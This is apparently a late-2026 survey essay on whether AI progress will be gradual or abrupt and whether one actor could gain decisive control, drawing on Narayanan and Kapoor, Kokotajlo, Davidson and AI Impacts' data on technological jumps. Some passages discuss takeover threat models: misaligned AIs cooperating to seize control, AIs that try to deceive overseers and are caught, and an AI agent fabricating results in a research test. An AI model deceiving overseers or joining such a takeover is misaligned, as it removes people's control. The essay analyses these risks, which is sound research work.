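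However, Perez's comparison of AI with plastics leaves out the possibility that AI, unlike plastics, might help invent the other technologies it needs. She accepts that AI could prepare the way for breakthroughs in biotechnology and nanotechnology, which may be at the center of a sixth revolution. If AI can supply some of the innovations that complement it, the constellation of technologies still matters, but people may not need 40 or 60 years to put it together.

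In "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how the diffusion of technology affects competition between countries. In their summary, the economic effect of a general-purpose technology depends far more on how well a country's companies and government use it than on whether the country invented it. They wrote that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones in AI models, but that China lagged significantly in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training. A rival can copy a model much faster than it can retrain a workforce. This argument is about economic strength, though, and the essay leaves out military AI. A new weapon can matter without spreading through the economy.

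Brooks had seen how much diffusion mattered in software. He called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in his field, because selling a program to *n* users in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to use standard payroll programs because they thought their own needs were too specialized. By the 1980s companies were buying such programs, though the programs had changed little. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford another $250,000 for custom software. The buyer of a $50,000 computer could not, and so changed its payroll procedures to fit the standard program.

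### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, has given people the wrong idea of a race to AGI. The bomb was a sensible goal because its explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and because its effects were immediate. It helped to end the war and soon changed relations between the great powers. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that AGI will have neither a clear moment of success nor immediate effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement at best.

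A better definition of AGI would not let people identify it on release. OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but whether a system meets that definition depends on the world as well as on the system. Even a very able AI cannot replace a medical researcher if society will not allow it to run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell on the day a model is released whether it will transform the economy, so people could recognize AGI only in retrospect.

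The medical example depends on their distinction between capability, the ability to solve a given task, and power, the ability to change the outside world. Power depends on the money, machinery and authority that people give to an AI. They believe that people can choose to keep AI a supervised tool however capable it becomes, and that companies will have good business reasons to do so. The distinction is useful, but the conclusion is less certain. Programmers have already given agents wide control over their code because it saves work. Competition may push companies or armies to go further, and a single one might be enough to give a very capable AI too much power.

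The essay predicts that AI's economic effects will take decades. Electricity, computers and the internet all took that long, because companies had to develop useful products, train people and reorganize their work. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because that growth continued for decades. Sectors that improve slowly also hold back the rest. In these conditions, a lead of a few months in AI models would hardly matter, and it would not last. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on AI, mostly in private companies, so secrets are hard to keep. The essay cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised analysts in early 2025 by how quickly it caught up. It predicts that AI will change the world through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks", a process very unlike a pivotal act.

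They allow for one large exception, recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because researchers also need computing power and real-world data, and tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if most adoption stayed slow, so they want systems that would give early warning of it. This concedes a good deal to the other side, whose case for a decisive lead depends mainly on recursive self-improvement.

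### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the longer statement of the theory, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. AI Futures Project replied that the paper focused on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. One of the paper's examples was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals buy such tools after long meetings and formal approval, but doctors had started using ChatGPT on their own, and 76% of the doctors in one study had consulted it for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% within a year.

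Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against reading too much into such figures. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The reply objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That is true, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT a question without any change to how the hospital is organized, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganization to be the slow part. The figures show quick access to AI, which is compatible with slow economic growth, but they weaken the claim that safety concerns will keep AI out of important decisions for decades.

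The reply also questions whether people can separate power from capability indefinitely. It agrees that restricting and monitoring AI is worth doing while AI is close to human level, partly because this gives people time to find something better. But it compares relying on these measures against a superintelligence to using ordinary internet security against a determined foreign intelligence service. It also calls the exclusion of military AI a mistake, since an arms race between countries is largely about armies. Both sides agree that AI's part in AI research will grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins.

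### The claims of 2025 in late 2026

That prediction has held up so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company first wrote everything themselves, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. But the scale is out of date, since the share of code that AI writes at Anthropic is now well over twice the share the AI Futures Project cited for Microsoft in 2025.

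Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about copying between countries is mostly right. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the leading models by some months. The gap may be wider than it looks, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

Narayanan and his co-author have changed their emphasis more than their theory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He said he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, reports that Narayanan predicted the same month that AI would do any task people can specify precisely enough, while people would keep the work that nobody has specified,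 including deciding what to do next. This is close to Brooks's division between saying and deciding what to say, and it has the same weakness, since AI may learn to do some of the deciding.

In November the pair and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization to study the obstacles to AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organizations will set the pace of social change. They now also ask whether the obstacles can be reduced. If clinical trials would delay new drugs designed with AI, for example, they want to know whether testing can be made faster.

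They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work such as research. Kapoor's team tested this by giving an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each. The original authors graded the papers it wrote. According to a *Nature* report that Huxiu reprinted as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (roughly, "Forget it, AI can't do your research yet", 2026), the system ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature convincingly and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. Its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, the graders may have preferred their own approach, and some experts thought a better setup would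 have solved part of the problem.

Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. Agents evidently cannot yet replace a research team, but they may still speed one up a great deal, because the researchers can choose the questions and judge the results while agents do most of the work in between.

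Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that AI is helping to improve AI but that this will not produce a sudden takeoff. It also observes that two or perhaps three companies are becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. This challenges the claim that nobody can keep a lead in invention. Even if knowledge spreads as quickly as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a competitor that knows how to build the next model must still be able to pay for it.

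## The view that gradual progress can still give one actor control

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, expected AI progress to be gradual but argued in late 2019 that one country or company could still pull far ahead. He thought people often made the mistake of assuming that gradual progress would keep rivals close together. He gave the example of rifles, which seem to have become a little more accurate each decade without any one design suddenly making them far more useful. The western European nations that could afford to make them still gained a large advantage over peoples who could not, and used it to conquer much of the world.

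He also thought that gradual progress could be fast. Between 2014 and late 2018, AI-generated faces went from crude black-and-white pictures to nearly photorealistic ones through a series of minor improvements and increasing computing power.

One weakness of the rifle example is that several European nations had rifles and kept one another in check. One of Barnett's readers also pointed out that a dominant country is different from a dominant AI, since the country might use many AI systems of varying ability. Anyone arguing that a single actor could take control has to explain how the leader would gain a decisive advantage over its nearest rivals as well as over those far behind.

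### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found in it

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to explain how gradual progress could still give one actor control. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the transition to powerful AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this forecast that the leading project would always have rivals only slightly behind it, and that these rivals would form coalitions against it.

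Kokotajlo began by comparing military strength to chess ratings. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have stood about 400 points above the rest of the world combined. By that estimate, a 30-year lead would have been enough for world conquest. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage requires a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years, which technology companies often have.

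No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because technical knowledge leaks from one economy to another. Britain passed laws to keep its early machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would have an easier task because it would have to guard its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States.

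One reader doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because Europe then did not produce enough fuel and steel to keep German tanks running. The reader also noted that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan despite invading with roughly a 30-year lead in weapons. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have won before its supplies ran out, but he had no good answer about Afghanistan.

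He found the more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas. If its rivals discover ten ideas a year, they are three years behind. Once they discover a hundred a year, the same 30 ideas put them less than four months behind.

Kokotajlo compared the competing companies to two identical cars that speed up on the ramp to a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The companies' lead behaves this way if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the companies are like cars pushed along by a strong wind. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a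 three-year lead throughout the transition would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo decided that his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is spread, the harder it is for one project to dominate. But he still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to dominate. He did not show how he arrived at 30%.

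Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government, because it might take the government over with AI's help, through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

### Gradual progress and misaligned AI

The actor that gains control might also be an AI or a group of AIs. Barnett thought gradual progress made this easier to prevent, since people could use existing AIs to monitor each slightly better one and shut down any that misbehaved. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, partly agreed in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Even if progress is very steep, he wrote, there will be AIs between harmless and overwhelmingly powerful, including some that try to deceive people but do it badly. A developer who tests for deception throughout training could catch them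 and stop. Researchers would then have real examples to learn from and more than one chance to get alignment right.

Kulveit warned that "continuity does not solve alignment" and may make some problems harder. If AI advances without a great leap, aligning one system of roughly human ability is not enough, because more systems will follow. He could imagine people aligning each such system almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, with no idea what was happening in the world.

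One of Barnett's readers described another way for people to lose control. Suppose developers learn to build AIs that are smarter than people and not aligned, but too weak to take over individually. These AIs mostly follow instructions, so they are very profitable. Each company that deploys more of them adds only slightly to the danger, but at some point the AIs may be strong enough together to take control. This takeover depends on the AIs cooperating, which is uncertain. If they did, stopping any one developer from getting far ahead would not prevent it.

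A reader of Kulveit's essay asked how continuity would help if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in a day. Kulveit answered that the developer could still stop the training partway. The developer could do so only with a way to detect the danger within hours already in place, so continuity mainly helps people who have prepared for it.

### Economic growth that widens a lead

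Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country leading in AI could gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage peacefully, by becoming much richer than all other countries combined.

Under ordinary exponential growth, one country could not outgrow the others, because economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI and robots could change this, because a country could use its output to make more workers, who would then produce enough to pay for still more. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

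His simplest model leaves out trade and copying. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *k* · *Y*<sub>0</sub> · *t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and that two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller one at 1%.

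| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2 |

The larger country's share of their combined output rises from two-thirds to 98% without a jump. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so the model must fail before then. The smaller country reaches an output of 2 that year, the larger one's starting level. It is always 50 years behind, just as the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp is always three seconds behind.

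This matters even if growth never becomes infinite. In a footnote, Forethought gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, that is a lead of 14 years. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead will equal seven doublings, and the leader's economy will be 128 times as large. Modest leads may also compound without recursive self-improvement, according to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026).

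### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so the size of a whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and, in Davidson's model, would outgrow it.

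This is why a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. It can then stop trading with the others and still outgrow them, so it can refuse any deal that would cost it the lead. If it had less than half, refusing to trade would make its share shrink toward zero, and others would have little reason to offer it better terms. Davidson adds that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

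He thinks AI might get it there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the American share would rise to about 73%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is only suggestive, because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output, and an economy that small has more room to grow relative to the others. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

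The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward. If its economy were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a favorable deal.

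This answer depends on how evenly the losses fall. Suppose the leader begins with 60 units of output and the others with 40. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose only one-third of theirs, the leader has 20 units left and the others have about 27, so the leader no longer has a majority. Losses could be this uneven if other countries make the parts that are hardest to replace. Davidson does not find the objection convincing, but a leader could not be sure in advance how much it would lose.

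### Copying

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, much more serious. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Discoveries have also spread in AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to think. Davidson believes that this graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

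In the table's example, the smaller country ended up so far behind because it was 50 years late. If copying always kept it within one year of the leader, the ratio in year 49 would be 2 instead of 51.

A leading country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, because those sales would help other countries learn how to make the technology. Customers could train their own models on the answers of an AI they had paid to use, and take apart any robot they bought. The buyer and seller would both gain, but the seller's country would lose some of its lead. A government could in principle charge other countries for what they learn, though this would take a lot of coordination.

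Even the new factories might be abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States and American companies would earn the most by putting their AIs to work there. Davidson imagines American AIs telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

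In an online exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo replied that copying happens at human speed. If one country's AIs made progress 100 times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere would still take about as long as ever to buy a product, work out how it was made and set up a factory, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because the important secrets would be held by AIs instead of people a spy could befriend. Kokotajlo was also unpersuaded by the example of the German factories, since European colonizers had built factories and railroads in Africa and India too.

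If the delay stays the same while growth accelerates, it matters more over time, like the six-month lead in the toy model of Bostrom's argument, which made little difference at first and a large one near the end.

Davidson asked why AI would not speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo said he was imagining a world where only one side had superintelligence. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germany, with AI six months behind, might well be unable to catch up in time. But he expected AI's improvement of its own software to stall eventually. Germany could then get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps years before robot factories had transformed the economy. They disagree mainly about whether factories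 could multiply within a few months.

Kokotajlo suggested that even Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he abandoned an example in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because the United States would catch up too quickly. A lead in AI apparently matters little if a rival has far more computing power.

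So far, copying has been fast. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese gap may grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Governments and companies may therefore be able to slow copying somewhat, but nine months is within the range of the past few years. These delays come from a period when people did most of the research, so they don't show what would happen if AI did nearly all of it in one country.

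In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that a long lead might be decisive even if no single step is. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, even if it could not dominate a rival at level 29. They doubt that anyone could get so far ahead, partly because a rival could steal the leader's model. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by well-funded states. A thief would still need enough chips and expertise to use the model and improve it.

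### The danger of a precedent, and Davidson's conclusion

The last objection Davidson considers is that a winning coalition would set a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. If they foresaw this, all 100 might prefer a rule against forming such coalitions. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and if the coalition were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. One reader wondered whether a government would still have that power once a small elite owned most of the AI.

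Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. Americans might not want to exclude other democracies and make the whole world poorer just to gain a larger share of it. He thinks the most likely path is for the United States and its allies to extend their current chip export controls so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it.

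He is similarly unsure whether a company could do it. In his example, a company is the only one with advanced AI and acquires factories and equipment worth $1 trillion. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's rivals will catch up in nine months, its equipment would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that he should have started counting when AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, which makes the plan more plausible, but he would still bet against it. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene before a company became more powerful than the government itself.

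### Resources, weapons and control

Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead, because the others could catch up once it reached the limits of what technology can do. Davidson responds that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the energy of the solar system would be vastly richer than one confined to this planet. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of that energy, it would keep its share even after the others had matched its technology. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly all of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar strategy on Earth, in which a leading country or company secures rare minerals or the best sites for power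 plants before others realize how valuable they are.

A country can also be much richer than its rivals and still be unable to dominate them. Davidson deliberately left war out of his essay, and Sam Winter-Levy, who studies nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him that this was a serious gap. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this. One reply to Winter-Levy was that a country with such a large lead would eventually develop technology that could stop an enemy from retaliating, though this is more speculative than the economic argument. Winter-Levy himself told Rodriguez in 2026 that deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

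Gradual progress would also give other countries time to react. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country will not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. If its rivals can see early that it will eventually gain one, they can interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries afraid of falling behind to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centers.

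A leader might try to avoid this by moving too fast for anyone to respond, but that would increase the risk of losing control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI gives a country a decisive advantage only if the country still controls that AI. Davidson's model can show one economy leaving all the others behind, but not whether people would still be running it.

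## How often technological progress jumps, and whether AI's does

People on every side of the argument about AI have appealed to history, mostly by citing favorite examples such as locomotives, rifles and the first nuclear pile. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) instead tried to count how often technologies had jumped far above their past trends. The research group wanted a starting point for judging whether AI would do the same.

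### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions to find inventions that looked likely to have caused a leap, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each invention they picked something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical data on it. They worked out how fast the measure had been improving and compared each new figure with the one expected from the earlier trend.

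They expressed the size of a jump in years. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units, has been growing by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general, if a measure that has been growing by *r* a year goes from *a* to *b* in *t* years, then

jump = (*b* − *a*) / *r* − *t*

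If growth has been exponential, at a continuous rate *g*, the first term becomes ln(*b*/*a*) / *g*.

AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equaled more. It called a jump robust if the new figure was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Deciding this took judgment, because many old records are so uneven that almost any new figure looks like a jump.

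The estimated size of a jump can depend more on the curve fitted to past progress than on the figures themselves. In summarizing the results, Grace (2020) compares explosives by how much TNT would do the same job. Explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500. A straight line through the earlier figures makes that jump equal to three million years of progress at the previous rate. An exponential curve through the same two figures makes it a little under 6,000 years, and AI Impacts, with more detailed data, estimates about 7,000.

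The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, like the one in Davidson's model of economic growth. Extrapolated, that curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. The trend did not continue, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

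### Ten clear cases

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than 100 years.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
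| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
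| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in the trends that had any. Most progress came in smaller steps, but in the trends with jumps, one or two events contributed a large share.

These figures are closer to upper bounds than to estimates for technology in general, because the researchers looked where they expected jumps. The choice of measures can add to this bias, since someone who already knows that a gun fired unusually high has a reason to collect figures on altitude. However, AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps, because it covered only a short period for some trends.

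The study also gives a rate of about one robust large jump per trend every thousand years. That probably understates the modern rate, because the average includes long stretches of ancient history with little data, and nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987. Even so, a forecaster who knew nothing else about a technology would have little reason to expect a century's progress at once.

### Jumps that mattered little, and inventions that did not jump

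Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. A boiler explosion killed six people on the ship's maiden voyage. It apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, could fire shells 25 miles into the air and hit Paris from 75 miles away, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but saw no reason to.

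Penicillin, in contrast, did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts also found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, although it had just two years of earlier contest results for comparison. AlexNet was the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and helped persuade researchers to turn to deep learning, the method behind today's AI. AI Impacts measured its error rate, which does not measure how many researchers would soon copy its design.

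A single invention can jump ahead on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they released more energy for their cost, though it had little evidence on this. They were therefore more useful for destroying a city with one aircraft than for moving a mountain cheaply. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. That was much faster than a ship, which needed more than a week, but the ship would still have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

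The telegraph is also the study's best example of one person changing the timing of an invention. The 1858 cable failed after about a month and, mostly for lack of support, it took eight years to get another working. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in much of his own money and kept founding new companies when others lost interest. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. But it would have made little difference to the size of the jump.

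Some important inventions sped up later progress without causing a clear jump. Book production in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterward. In superconductors, a jump came with faster progress. The record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace suggests that in such cases the jump is often just the start of a faster trend. Anyone watching at the time would not have known whether more surprising results would follow the first.

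### Thresholds

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If the airplane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

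Over the next 16 years airplanes became faster and flew farther, but their gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until their range reached 1,600 miles. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. This jump in the record reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once, without a corresponding jump in airplane performance.

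The intercontinental missile had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its initial speed. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, 24 times the speed of the Lockheed Constellation airliner that set the record in 1945, and a slower missile would fall short. Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first still holds, since shorter-range rockets had existed for years, but they did not count toward the record.

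Grace points out that someone who had tracked the speed of rockets and airplanes could have predicted this jump. A sudden result may therefore surprise only people who were tracking the wrong measure. But it is hard to know in advance which threshold matters and how far away it is.

Crossing a threshold does not necessarily put one competitor far ahead, either. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, encouraged by a large prize from the *Daily Mail*. Alcock and Brown beat the ships by 351 years of progress, but they did not lead the other pilots by that much. If several developers are improving at similar rates, they may all reach the same threshold within months of each other.

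Nuclear weapons also had a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but Grace lists other possible causes of the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission. A bomb was already worth an enormous effort by the time they understood it was possible, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI differs in at least two of these respects. Investors have known for years what it might be worth and have already spent heavily on it, though it could still have a hidden threshold.

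### Hanson's citation test

Hanson, who thinks innovation comes mostly in small pieces, proposed using citations to check whether machine learning is an exception, a test that does not require centuries of records. Large advances should attract more citations than small ones, so if machine learning advanced in unusually large jumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. Earlier research had found that most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this distribution too, and said a clear difference would change his mind.

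He soon added the possible objection that researchers may cite a paper according to its rank in its field, whatever the size of the advance. One field's best paper might double the speed of every computer, while another's saves 2% of the electricity. If everyone in each field cites its best paper, the two fields' citation distributions look alike.

The similarity of citation patterns across fields makes the test easy to run, but it is also a reason to doubt the test. Either nearly all fields are equally lumpy, which would be surprising, or citations do not reflect the differences between them. Papers that already have many citations also tend to attract more, which can turn a small early advantage into a large one. Citation counts also omit the methods that AI companies now keep secret. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

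AI Impacts' later finding on how much progress comes from large jumps is more direct evidence, because it is based on measures of performance. It mostly supports Hanson, since 86% of the progress did not come from large jumps, even in trends chosen for their jumps. But the average covers trends as different as cathedral heights and the bandwidth of optical fiber, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

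### Whether AI has jumped or sped up

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the longest-running measure of AI agents' abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it and found that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The time horizon of the best public models has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

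Single releases have sometimes run ahead of the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* compares two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with time horizons of about five and 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so by AI Impacts' method it is a jump of about six months. With the 131-day doubling time, it is a jump of about three months. The paper concludes that its author's earlier guess of a 24-hour best time horizon by the end of 2026 was too low. That guess now looks only slightly low, although METR has changed its tasks.

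Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look small when a technology improves this quickly, so the six months here can't be compared fairly with the centuries in the table. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, a jump of ten years would multiply it by about 145,000. A model that could do an hour's work would be followed directly by one that could do 70 years' work. AI could therefore change very abruptly by everyday standards without meeting even AI Impacts' definition of a moderate jump.

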